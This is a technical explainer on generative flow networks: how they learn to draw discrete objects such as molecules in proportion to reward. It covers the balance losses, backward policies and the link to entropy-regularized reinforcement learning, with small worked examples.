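# Generative flow networks and other neural samplers that draw discrete objects in proportion to reward

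## What does it mean to sample in proportion to a reward, and why train a network to do it?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds discrete objects piece by piece. It is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score, called its reward, so an object with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* that if the reward arrives only at the end and nothing else enters the objective, the best strategy is to produce the single highest-scoring object every time.

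*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a way to generate varied molecules for laboratory testing. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) surveys later applications to biological sequences, evolutionary trees, combinatorial optimization and the fine-tuning of large language models.

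Discrete objects differ by whole steps, so there is nothing halfway between a molecule with six carbon atoms and one with seven. Nearly all the interesting cases are also compositional, meaning that the objects are made of parts that can be recombined into other objects. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) gives the examples of molecules made of fragments, proteins made of amino acids, graphs made of edges and, more loosely, sentences made of words. Similarly, a schedule is a set of jobs in some order, and a plan is a sequence of actions. In each case, a network can start from nothing, add one part at a time, and choose when to stop.

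### Reward, partition function, target

Write R(x) for the reward of a finished object x. It is a non-negative number, and most of the theory asks for a strictly positive one, because the training losses take its logarithm. Half-built objects usually earn nothing. The sum of the rewards of all possible objects is the partition function, a name from statistical physics:

$$Z = \sum_{x} R(x)$$

Dividing by Z turns rewards into probabilities that add up to one. The result is the target distribution, which the sampler should match:

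$$p(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}$$

Suppose three objects, A, B and C, have rewards 10, 9 and 1. The rewards sum to Z = 20, so a perfect sampler produces A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%. A maximizer produces only A, although B's reward is 90% as high. If A turns out to have a defect that the reward doesn't reflect, the maximizer's user has no other candidate to try.

How strongly should the sampler favour the better objects? The usual control is the reward exponent, β: raise every reward to the power β before normalizing. The ratio between the probabilities of any two objects then becomes

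$$\frac{p_\beta(x)}{p_\beta(y)} = \left(\frac{R(x)}{R(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

so a gap in reward widens geometrically as β grows. If one thinks in terms of a utility U with R = exp(U), the same operation gives a target proportional to exp(βU).

| Target | A (reward 10) | B (reward 9) | C (reward 1) | Average reward per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.7 |
| β = 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 9.1 |
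| β = 4 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 0.006% | 9.6 |
| β = 16 | 84.4% | 15.6% | practically 0 | 9.8 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Adding a constant to every reward changes how a proportional sampler behaves, but not which object a maximizer picks. If every score rises by 10, the maximizer still picks A, but the rewards become 20, 19 and 11, and C's share of the samples rises from 5% to 22%. Whoever writes the reward function therefore also decides, perhaps without meaning to, how selective the sampler will be.

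The exponent can matter far more in a large space than it does with three objects, because poor objects tend to outnumber good ones. A standard toy problem illustrates this. *Trajectory balance* (2022) sets it up as a grid in several dimensions. A walk starts at the zero corner, raises one coordinate by one at each step, and can stop at any point. The object is the cell where it stops. With four dimensions and eight positions along each, there are 4,096 cells. Sixteen of them, near the corners, are peaks, another 240 form plateaus around the peaks, and the remaining 3,840 carry a small background reward. If the background reward is 0.1, a plateau cell has a reward of 0.6 and a peak has a reward of 2.6.

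This space is small enough to sum by hand, which gives Z = 569.6. A perfect sampler therefore draws a peak about 7% of the time and the low-reward background about 67% of the time. If the reward is raised to the fourth power, it draws a peak 96% of the time and the background about once in two thousand draws. So even when a sampler draws exactly in proportion to reward, the quality of a typical sample depends on the exponent and on how many mediocre objects there are.

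### The search for varied molecules

Bengio, Jain and their co-authors, most of them at the Quebec AI institute Mila, were motivated by drug discovery, which often runs in rounds. Chemists test a large batch of candidates, learn from the results and choose the next batch. The most important tests are slow and expensive, so chemists choose candidates using a model that predicts the results. This proxy is quick to query but sometimes wrong. If a batch consists of near-copies of the molecule it scores highest, and its predictions for that family are wrong, the round is wasted. Bengio and his colleagues argue that it is better to sample the batch around the modes of the reward, meaning its separate high-reward peaks.

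In their main experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained the network to assemble small molecules from fragments. The reward was a proxy's estimate of how tightly the molecule binds to a particular enzyme. They compared the GFlowNet with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and MARS, an older kind of molecule sampler. Among each method's thousand best molecules, the average pairwise similarity (on a scale where 1 means identical) was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 modes with a reward above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100. When they trained on the fourth power of the reward, the sampled molecules generally scored higher, as expected with a larger β.

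Those figures measure variety among high scorers, but a sampler can find many modes without visiting them in the right proportions. Studies also define "mode" differently, so their mode counts are not comparable. Here it meant a distinct molecular skeleton above a reward threshold. In a test with 120-bit strings, Whitammer and colleagues hid 60 reference strings and counted one as found once the sampler produced a string within 28 edits of it. The term for the opposite failure, mode collapse, is used more consistently. In *GFlowState*, Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) describe it as the sampler finding one rewarding region and no longer visiting the others.

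Safety researchers have a related reason to prefer samplers. When a score only approximates what people want, a maximizer tends to pick the object whose score is most inflated, while an exact sampler draws that object with probability only R(x)/Z. Quantilizers are based on the same idea. They are agents that sample an action from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution instead of taking the highest-scoring action.

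In other problems, the proportions themselves are the answer. In Bayesian statistics, if the reward of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it, the target distribution is the posterior, which gives how strongly to believe each hypothesis after seeing the data. Deleu works with hypotheses about cause and effect, represented as graphs. Several graphs may explain a dataset equally well but predict different effects of an intervention, so picking one arbitrarily can lead to unsafe decisions. A sampler that finds all the good graphs but draws them with the wrong frequencies gives a wrong estimate of the uncertainty.

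### Why not just add up the rewards?

On the grid, we could compute Z with a line of arithmetic. But there are up to about 10<sup>16</sup> fragment-built molecules, and summing over all of them at a million evaluations a second would take over three hundred years. The 120-bit strings number about 10<sup>36</sup>. Without Z, we can't compute any object's target probability, but we can still easily compare two objects, since Z cancels from the ratio R(x)/R(y). Markov chain Monte Carlo, the older way to sample from such targets, relies on this cancellation. It moves between neighbouring objects, accepting or rejecting each move based on a ratio. This works but can take very long when the peaks are far apart.

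A GFlowNet amortizes the work of sampling. Training takes a lot of computation but happens once, and each sample afterward takes one short run of construction steps, at most eight in the molecule experiment. The samples are drawn independently, so computation grows linearly with batch size. In methods that get variety by comparing candidates in pairs, it grows at least quadratically, a difference that Bengio and colleagues thought important for laboratories that can test a hundred thousand candidates at once.

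Amortization makes the search easier only if the high-reward objects have some pattern that a network can learn. A drawing in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) shows three known modes at three corners of a regular arrangement, and a learner that generalizes may guess that there is a fourth at the empty corner. If the modes are scattered at random, the learner has no basis for such a guess. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) concede in *GFlowNet Foundations* that training then becomes as intractable as the sampling it was supposed to replace. In the molecule experiment, training covered up to a million molecules out of as many as 10<sup>16</sup>, or one in ten billion, so the network's probabilities for nearly the whole space are extrapolations.

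### A score in place of a dataset

The most familiar generative models, such as those that write text or make images, learn from a dataset to produce similar objects with roughly the same frequencies. A GFlowNet instead learns from a function that can score any object, and has no collection of examples that already shows the right frequencies.

Molecule designers had trained generative models on known good molecules. Bengio and colleagues object that this discards information, because it ignores bad molecules and treats excellent ones the same as decent ones. Training on a reward can also lead to good molecules outside the dataset. Bengio and colleagues trained their proxy on 300,000 molecules, of which only 233 scored above 8. Their best GFlowNet run found 2,339 distinct molecules that scored above 8, and only 39 of those were in the dataset.

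That result is probably overstated because the scores came from the proxy, whose mean squared error on test molecules was 0.6, or a typical error of about 0.8 points on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 10. A sampler trained on the proxy's scores also learns the proxy's errors. Some molecules selected for scoring above 8 will have inflated scores, and the proxy's training data contained few molecules of that quality.

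### Measuring the distance from the target

No trained network matches its target exactly, so one needs a measure of the gap. Let p be the target and q the distribution that the sampler actually produces. The simplest measure is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference, which is the form used in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026):

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |q(x) - p(x)|$$

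The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no object in common. For any set of objects, the sampler's probability of drawing from that set differs from the correct probability by at most TV.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. It comes in two directions, depending on which distribution does the averaging. The names below follow *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024):

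$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

An example with two objects shows how the measures differ. If their rewards are 3 and 1, their target probabilities are 75% and 25%.

| Sampler's probabilities | TV | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% / 49% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
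| 99% / 1% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 100% / 0% (a maximizer) | 0.25 | 0.29 | infinite |

TV is nearly the same for all three. Forward KL is infinite if the sampler gives zero probability to anything the target includes. Reverse KL penalizes such omissions much less. A sampler that covers fifty of a hundred equally good modes and ignores the rest has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, which looks like a moderate error. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy by the sum of the two KL divergences, so that both kinds of error count. TV is also insensitive to errors on rare objects. If the target gives an object a probability of one in a million, a sampler can produce it a thousand times too often while TV stays near 0.001.

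The measure that punishes neglect is unfortunately the hard one to compute. Reverse KL is an average over the sampler's own draws, and those are free. Forward KL is an average over draws from the target, which are exactly what nobody has. One can reweight the sampler's own draws to imitate the target's, but a region that the sampler never enters contributes no draws to reweight. Even the reverse direction comes with a catch, visible once R(x)/Z replaces p(x):

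$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\bigl[\log q(x) - \log R(x)\bigr] + \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on the sampler, so we can reduce the divergence by training without knowing Z. But without Z we can't calculate how much divergence remains. Also, q(x) is a sum over every order in which the network could have assembled x, and a molecule may have a great many such orders. GFlowNets avoid computing this sum by treating probability as a flow through the construction steps.

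## How does a generative flow network learn the right probabilities?

A network that builds objects step by step needs the right probabilities at every step, including early steps far from any reward. Bengio and colleagues find them by treating probability like water flowing through pipes. Each construction step is a pipe, and the amount of water reaching each finished object must equal its reward.

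### Flow through a graph of construction steps

Suppose an object is any non-empty set of two items, a and b. The rewards are 1 for {a}, 1 for {b} and 4 for {a,b}, so the total reward Z is 6. A perfect sampler draws {a} and {b} with probability 1/6 each, and {a,b} with probability 2/3.

Construction starts from the empty set. Each partly built or finished object is a state, and each allowed step is an arrow from one state (the parent) to another (the child). Every step adds something, so no path can return to an earlier state, which makes the structure a directed acyclic graph. The graph also needs a "stop" arrow out of every state that counts as an object, because a finished object such as {a} can also be a halfway point to {a,b}. A trajectory is a full path from the empty set to a stop. Of the four trajectories here, one ends with {a}, one with {b}, and two with {a,b}, since either item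 can be added first.

Now assign a non-negative number, the flow, to each arrow. The flows must satisfy two conditions:

- At every state except the empty set, the total flow in equals the total flow out.
- The flow on the stop arrow of object x equals R(x).

With three objects, we can find such flows by working backward from the rewards. Four units must leave {a,b} by its stop arrow, so four must enter, and we have to choose how many come from {a} and how many from {b}. The backward policy sets this split by giving, for each state, the probability that each parent came just before it. If the two parents are equally likely, two units come from each. Two units then flow from {a} to {a,b} and one leaves by {a}'s stop arrow, so the flow through {a} is 3. The flow through {b} is also 3, so the flow through the empty set is 6.

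The forward policy, which actually builds the objects, chooses each step in proportion to its flow:

$$P_F(s'\mid s)=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)} \qquad\qquad P_B(s\mid s')=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s')}$$

Here F(s) is the total flow through state s, and the second formula gives the backward policy in the same terms.

| Step | Flow | Probability under the forward policy |
|---|---|---|
| empty set → {a} | 3 | 1/2 |
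| empty set → {b} | 3 | 1/2 |
| {a} → stop | 1 | 1/3 |
| {a} → {a,b} | 2 | 2/3 |
| {b} → stop | 1 | 1/3 |
| {b} → {a,b} | 2 | 2/3 |
| {a,b} → stop | 4 | 1 |

The sampler therefore draws {a} with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. It reaches {a,b} through each of the two orders with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, or 2/3 in total. If we had counted the reward of 4 once for each order, as plain entropy-regularized reinforcement learning does, the sampler would have drawn {a,b} 80% of the time.

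### Why balanced flow gives the right answer

For any such graph, we want to show that a sampler that follows the forward policy visits each state s with probability F(s)/F(s<sub>0</sub>), where s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state.

This is true of s<sub>0</sub> itself, because every trajectory starts there. Now take any other state s′ and suppose that the claim holds for all its parents. The sampler arrives at s′ by visiting some parent and then choosing the arrow to s′, so

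$$\Pr(\text{visit } s')=\sum_{s}\frac{F(s)}{F(s_0)}\cdot\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)}=\frac{1}{F(s_0)}\sum_{s}F(s\to s')=\frac{F(s')}{F(s_0)}$$

The last equality uses the first condition, that flow in equals flow out. Since the graph has no loops, we can list the states so that each comes after its parents, and the claim follows for every state by induction along the list.

The sampler finishes with x if it visits x and then stops, which has probability F(x)/F(s<sub>0</sub>) × R(x)/F(x) = R(x)/F(s<sub>0</sub>). These probabilities must add up to one, so F(s<sub>0</sub>) equals the sum of all the rewards, the partition function Z. Each object therefore appears with probability R(x)/Z, however many ways there are to build it. The flow out of the starting state also gives the value of Z, which we otherwise couldn't compute in a large space.

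### Four ways to check the balance

Working backward from all 10<sup>16</sup> molecules is infeasible, so a GFlowNet uses a neural network to estimate the flows or the policies. Training reduces a balance loss, which measures how inconsistent the estimates are with each other and with the rewards. The four main versions of this loss differ in what the network estimates and where they check the estimates.

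**Flow matching** is the original loss. The network estimates the flow on every arrow, and the loss compares the inflow and outflow of one state:

$$L_{FM}(s)=\left(\log\frac{\sum_{s'}F(s'\to s)}{\sum_{s''}F(s\to s'')}\right)^2$$

The lower sum includes the stop arrow, whose flow is fixed at R(s).

The logarithm is needed because flows differ enormously in size. The 120-bit strings from the previous section have rewards between 1 and about 2.7, but there are more than 10<sup>36</sup> strings, so the flow out of the empty string is more than 10<sup>36</sup>. A network can't accurately output numbers that far apart, but their natural logarithms run only from 0 to about 84. The log-ratio also penalizes an error by a factor of two equally wherever it happens. Bengio and colleagues add a small constant, close to the smallest reward, to both sums so that mismatches between tiny flows matter less.

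Flow matching takes a lot of computation because adding up the inflow of a state means running the network on every parent of that state, and a molecule can have many parents. Trajectory balance doesn't need this sum. When Whitammer and colleagues used it instead, training on the molecule task ran up to five times as fast.

**Detailed balance**, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in *GFlowNet Foundations*, removes the sums by checking one arrow at a time. The network outputs an estimate of the flow through each state, a forward policy and a backward policy. For an arrow from s to s′, the flow computed from the parent's end should equal the flow computed from the child's end:

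$$L_{DB}(s\to s')=\left(\log\frac{F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)}{F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s')}\right)^2$$

In the example, the arrow from {a} to {a,b} carries a flow of 2, whether calculated forward from {a} (3 × 2/3) or backward from {a,b} (4 × 1/2). If the two calculations agree on every arrow, flow is conserved. The backward probabilities from s′ to its parents sum to one, so the total flow into s′ is F(s′). The total flow out is F(s′) too, because the forward probabilities from s′ also sum to one.

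If the network can stop at any state, it doesn't need to learn the state flows. The flow on the stop arrow from a state s equals R(s), and it also equals F(s) times the probability of stopping there, so F(s) is R(s) divided by that probability. Substituting this into the detailed balance condition leaves only the two policies and the rewards. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) uses this form to sample causal graphs, which it builds one edge at a time, because every graph along the way is a complete hypothesis. It can also hold the backward policy fixed, so that the network learns only the forward policy.

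**Trajectory balance** comes from multiplying the detailed balance conditions along a whole trajectory. Each intermediate state flow appears once on each side and cancels. What remains is Z at the start and the reward at the end:

$$L_{TB}(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\prod_{t}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(x)\,\prod_{t}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

The network learns a forward policy, a backward policy and an estimate of Z. For the trajectory that adds a, then b, then stops, Z times the forward probabilities is 6 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 2, and the reward times the backward probability is 4 × 1/2 = 2.

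A short proof shows that this version is correct. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the two sides of the equation are equal, and they stay equal when summed over all the trajectories that end in x. The left side becomes Z times the sampler's probability of producing x. On the right, the backward probabilities of all the ways to take x apart sum to one, because any way of taking it apart eventually reaches the starting state. The right side is therefore R(x), and the sampler draws x with probability R(x)/Z.

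**Subtrajectory balance** applies the same comparison to any stretch of a trajectory, from step m to step n. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, developed it into a training method:

$$L_{SubTB}(s_m\to\dots\to s_n)=\left(\log\frac{F(s_m)\,\prod_{t=m+1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{F(s_n)\,\prod_{t=m+1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

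When the stretch ends at a finished object, the reward replaces F(s<sub>n</sub>). A trajectory of n steps contains n(n+1)/2 such stretches. Madan and colleagues take a weighted average of the loss over all of them, giving a stretch of length k the weight λ<sup>k</sup>. The loss becomes detailed balance as λ goes to zero, because only single steps count, and trajectory balance as λ grows without limit, because only the full trajectory counts. With three steps and λ = 0.9, the single steps get 53% of the weight, the two-step stretches 32% and the whole trajectory 14%. Averaging over all the stretches adds little computation, because the network still runs only once per state and the rest is arithmetic on its outputs.

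Whether the sampler learns the right probabilities depends on which stretches we check. Deleu warns that subtrajectory balance isn't sufficient for this in general, and the three-object example shows how it can fail. Suppose we check only stretches of exactly two steps, and the network chooses evenly whenever it has a choice. Let the state flows be 4 for the empty set, 4 for {a}, 4 for {b} and 2 for {a,b}. Every two-step stretch then balances, but the sampler draws {a,b} half the time instead of two-thirds of the time. Checking single steps or whole trajectories as well would expose the error.

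### Variance, bias and distance from the reward

The losses also differ in how quickly and reliably they propagate reward information to earlier steps. If the sampler finds a high-reward object after a hundred steps, a detailed balance update first corrects the estimates at the last step, and later updates carry the correction back toward the start. A trajectory balance update adjusts all hundred steps and Z at once.

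Trajectory balance gives noisier updates than losses that use learned estimates of the flow at intermediate states. If two trajectories share their first fifty steps and then diverge, trajectory balance adjusts the shared steps to agree with whatever happened afterward, which is partly luck. A learned estimate of the flow at the fiftieth state averages over this luck, so using it reduces the variance of the updates. But while the estimate is still wrong, it introduces bias by pushing the updates in a systematically wrong direction.

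Madan and colleagues measured this trade-off on an 8 × 8 grid, using a table of separate parameters instead of a neural network so that only the choice of loss mattered. They computed each loss's gradient, the direction in which it would change the parameters, on 1,024 trajectories and compared it with gradients from small batches of those trajectories. The small-batch gradients agreed best with the large-batch gradient for detailed balance, worst for trajectory balance, and in between for subtrajectory balance. The researchers then used the large-batch gradient of trajectory balance as the reference for bias. In the middle of training, small batches of subtrajectory balance estimated that reference better than small batches of trajectory balance itself.

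| Loss | What the network learns | Where it compares flows | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Flow on every arrow | One state | Slow spread of reward information; costly when states have many parents |
| Detailed balance | State flows, forward and backward policies | One arrow | Low variance, high bias, slow spread |
| Trajectory balance | Z, forward and backward policies | One whole trajectory | Low bias, high variance, fast spread |
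| Subtrajectory balance | State flows, forward and backward policies | Stretches of any length | In between, set by λ |

The advantage of subtrajectory balance seems to grow with trajectory length. Madan and colleagues generated protein sequences of 237 steps, scored them with a model that predicts fluorescence, and averaged the scores of each method's best hundred samples. Subtrajectory balance reached 1.18, trajectory balance 0.76, and flow matching 0.30. Flow matching coincides with detailed balance when there is only one order of construction, as there is here. The gap was much smaller on antimicrobial peptides of at most 60 steps, where the scores were 0.96, 0.90 and 0.78 in the same order. These averages cover only the best samples, so they don't measure whether each method sampled in proportion to reward. The molecule task is a more relevant test, because Madan and colleagues compared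 each held-out molecule's probability with its reward. The correlation was higher with subtrajectory balance than with either alternative, and it depended less on the other training settings.

### One training iteration

We can train a network on the same three objects with trajectory balance. In this example, the untrained network chooses evenly among its options, and its estimate of Z is 4. The backward policy is fixed and also chooses evenly.

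1. Draw a trajectory from the current forward policy. Say it adds a, then b, and stops.
2. Compute the reward of the finished object, which is 4.
3. Compute the two sides of the balance. The forward side is 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 and the backward side is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The loss is the square of log(1/2), about 0.48.
4. Change the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The forward side is too small, so the estimate of Z goes up, and so do the probabilities of adding a first and of going on from {a} to {a,b}.

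A plain gradient step of size 0.1 on log Z raises Z from 4 to about 4.6, which also changes the loss on other trajectories. Before the update, the trajectory that stops at {a} had a forward side of 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1. This equals its reward, so its loss was zero even though the sampler drew {a} 25% of the time instead of the correct 17%. With Z at 4.6, the forward side is about 1.15, so the next update on this trajectory will make stopping at {a} less likely. Each update changes the loss on other trajectories through the shared parameters, and this continues until the two sides match on all four trajectories.

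In practice, each update uses a batch of trajectories. In their grid experiments, Whitammer and colleagues used 16 per update and up to a million in total, and set the learning rate for log Z to 100 times that of the policies.

The training trajectories needn't come from the forward policy alone. At each step, Madan and colleagues choose uniformly among the allowed steps with a small probability ε, and otherwise follow the forward policy. Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, had example objects to learn from, so they generated some trajectories by starting at an example and running the backward policy until nothing of it was left. These trajectories pass through regions that the forward policy may rarely visit.

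Training on such data usually requires a correction. Suppose a method minimizes an average over the sampler's own draws, and the sampler would take some trajectory once in a million draws while the training scheme takes it once in a hundred. To keep the average right, this trajectory needs an importance weight of 1/10,000. When the sampler takes a trajectory more often than the training scheme does, the weight can be huge, and a few draws then dominate the estimate.

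A balance loss needs no importance weights, because each trajectory has its own equation, which holds or fails regardless of how often the trajectory is drawn. If the network can satisfy all the equations at once, changing how often each trajectory is drawn doesn't change the solution. The choice of trajectories does affect how quickly training reaches that solution, and which errors remain if training stops before the loss reaches zero.

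### What the guarantee requires

The proofs by Bengio and colleagues and Whitammer and colleagues guarantee exact sampling under two conditions. The loss must be zero, which requires a network flexible enough to represent the solution, and every possible trajectory must have a nonzero chance of appearing in training.

It's easy to see what goes wrong without the second condition. Suppose that training never draws the trajectory that adds b first and then a. The other three trajectories can then reach zero loss with Z = 4. The network adds a first with probability 3/4 and goes on from there to {a,b} with probability 2/3; if it adds b first, it always stops. Anyone who checks the balance on the trajectories seen in training finds it perfect:

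| Trajectory | Forward side | Backward side |
|---|---|---|
| a, stop | 4 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1 | 1 |
| b, stop | 4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| a, b, stop | 4 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 |
| b, a, stop (never drawn) | 0 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 |

Yet the sampler draws {a,b} half the time instead of two-thirds of the time. Training on its own samples will never correct this, because it never takes the missing step. A single draw of the fourth trajectory would be enough to detect the error, since its log-ratio is infinite.

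Training can't meet the conditions exactly in real problems, because it reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible objects. The sampling probabilities are also inexact when the loss is small but not zero. Hu and colleagues prove that the error in the samples then depends on both the size of the loss and how well training covers the places where the forward and backward flows differ.

### What the backward policy is free to do

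We chose an even backward policy for the example, but the proofs never used that. For any backward policy that gives every parent some probability, there is exactly one forward policy that satisfies the balance conditions, and it always samples the objects in the right proportions. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) proves a matching result for graphs in which construction can loop back on itself. In the example, the only choice is how to split the four units of {a,b} between its two parents:

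| Share of {a,b}'s flow that comes through {a} | Flow through {a} and {b} | Probability of adding a first | Probability of going on from {a} and from {b} | Probability of drawing {a,b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 and 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 and 1/2 | 2/3 |
| nearly 1 | nearly 5 and 1 | nearly 5/6 | nearly 4/5 and 0 | 2/3 |

The backward policy thus affects how the sampler reaches an object but not the object's probability. The simplest choice is to fix the backward policy as uniform over parents. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the objects are strings of bits filled in any order, this choice gives the forward policy with the greatest entropy, so the sampler spreads its choices as widely as the rewards allow. Whitammer and colleagues also use it for molecules, because a network that outputs probabilities over a molecule's parents would need to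 be consistent across every way of drawing the same molecule, and that is hard to build into a network.

The loss can also train the backward policy along with the forward one, so that the two can settle on whichever of the many solutions is easiest to reach. On a 64 × 64 grid, Whitammer and colleagues found that training both converged much faster than using a uniform backward policy. The learned samplers tended to take all their steps in one direction before taking any in the other. Whitammer and colleagues suggest that this is easier for a network to represent because, over much of the grid, it needs only a fixed pair of probabilities, one for continuing and one for stopping. A uniform backward policy requires probabilities that change from cell to cell.

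### The pessimistic backward policy

*Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same freedom to deal with missing trajectories. A large object may have a vast number of construction orders, but only a few appear in training. Each observed order accounts for only its share of the object's reward, and the observed data do not force the forward policy to supply the rest through the unobserved orders.

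In their small example, one object has reward 1 and three construction orders, and another has reward 1/2 and only one. If training includes only one order for each object and the backward policy weights orders equally, the observed flow is 1/3 for the higher-reward object and 1/2 for the other. A sampler that fits these flows and gives no probability to the unseen orders draws the lower-reward object 60% of the time, although the target is 33% and both training rewards are correct.

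Their remedy is to train the backward policy to regard the observed orders as the likely ones. They keep a store of all trajectories seen so far and train the backward policy to give them high probability, by minimizing

$$\ell_{PBP}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\ \text{from the store}}\bigl[\log P_B(\tau\mid x)\bigr]$$

In each round, the method draws new trajectories, adds them to the store, takes several gradient steps on this loss, and then updates the forward policy and Z with an ordinary balance loss. It is pessimistic in that it assigns little flow to unobserved orders.

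In the three-object example, with the order "b, then a" still missing, the backward policy moves toward sending all four units of {a,b} through {a}. The observed trajectory then has to carry nearly the whole reward of 4. Zero loss requires Z to be close to 6, and the sampler draws {a,b} almost two-thirds of the time, as it should. The target is the same as before, because only the split among orders has changed.

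Jang and colleagues also show that the total variation distance between the sampler and the target is at most the share of the target's flow on unobserved trajectories, plus a term for errors on the observed ones. In our example with the even backward policy, the unobserved order carries 2 of the 6 units of flow, so the first term is 1/3, while the actual distance is 1/6. The pessimistic policy shrinks the first term by moving flow onto observed trajectories.

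The experiments covered eight benchmarks with three random seeds each. On a 16 × 16 × 16 grid with a background reward of 0.001, the method found all the modes in all three runs within 100,000 trajectories, and its samples approached the target distribution faster than with uniform, jointly trained or maximum-entropy backward policies. The grid results are the most direct evidence that the method samples more nearly in proportion to reward, because the target distribution can be computed exactly there. On molecules and RNA sequences, the reported gains are mainly in the number of modes and the average score of the best hundred samples.

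Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a backward policy favouring familiar orders makes training exploit what it has already found and explore less. They suggest training the backward policy more slowly, or combining it with a training scheme that explores more. The method also can't help with an object that training has never produced, because the backward policy can only redistribute the reward of objects already in the store.

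## What other methods train a network towards the same distribution?

A network that builds an object in steps and receives a reward at the end can be treated as a reinforcement learning agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning would train it to maximize the reward, but a popular variant also rewards randomness. With one correction to the rewards, this variant has the same solution as a GFlowNet.

### Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus

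Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, also called maximum-entropy or soft reinforcement learning, trains an agent to maximize its expected total reward plus a bonus, weighted by a coefficient λ, for the entropy of its choices at every state it visits. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. An even choice between two steps has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, and a choice made with certainty has an entropy of zero.

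If every step has a definite outcome, the bonuses along the way add up, on average, to the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories. Write q(τ) for the probability that the agent takes trajectory τ, and r(τ) for the total reward it collects there. With λ = 1, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[r(\tau)-\log q(\tau)\bigr]=\log\sum_{\tau'}e^{r(\tau')}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_r),\qquad p_r(\tau)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{r(\tau')}}$$

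The agent can't change the first term on the right, so it does best by bringing the KL divergence to zero. It then takes each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the only reward is log R(x) at the end, each trajectory that ends in x has probability proportional to R(x).

However, this weight applies to each trajectory, not each object. In the three-object example, the four trajectories get weights of 1, 1, 4 and 4, so the agent draws {a,b} 80% of the time instead of 67%. Bengio and colleagues had noticed this path-count bias in 2021. If n(x) trajectories lead to x, the agent samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x).

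A set of eight items that can be added in any order has 40,320 construction orders, and a set of three has 6. Because of this bias, an agent trained this way would sample the set of eight 6,720 times as often as the set of three if both had the same reward.

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) removes the bias toward objects that can be built in many orders. It fixes a backward policy and gives the agent an extra reward of log P<sub>B</sub>(s | s′) for each step from s to s′. This reward is never positive, and it tends to be most negative where s′ has many parents. The weight of a trajectory becomes R(x) times the product of the backward probabilities along it. These products sum to one over all the trajectories that lead to x, so the weights of those trajectories add up to R(x).

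The optimal agent can be computed backward from the end. The value V(s) of a state s satisfies exp(V(s)) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)), where the sum runs over the steps a available at s, r(s, a) is the step's reward, and s′ is the state it leads to.

| Quantity in the example | Reward log R only | With log P<sub>B</sub> added |
|---|---|---|
| exp(value) at {a,b} | 4 | 4 |
| exp(value) at {a} | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3 |
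| exp(value) at the empty set | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Probability of going on from {a} | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Probability of drawing {a,b} | 4/5 | 2/3 |

The right-hand column contains the flows from the previous section. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that, at λ = 1, the optimal policy is always the GFlowNet's forward policy and the value of a state is the logarithm of its flow. This gives a second reason, besides numerical convenience, for the logarithms in the balance losses.

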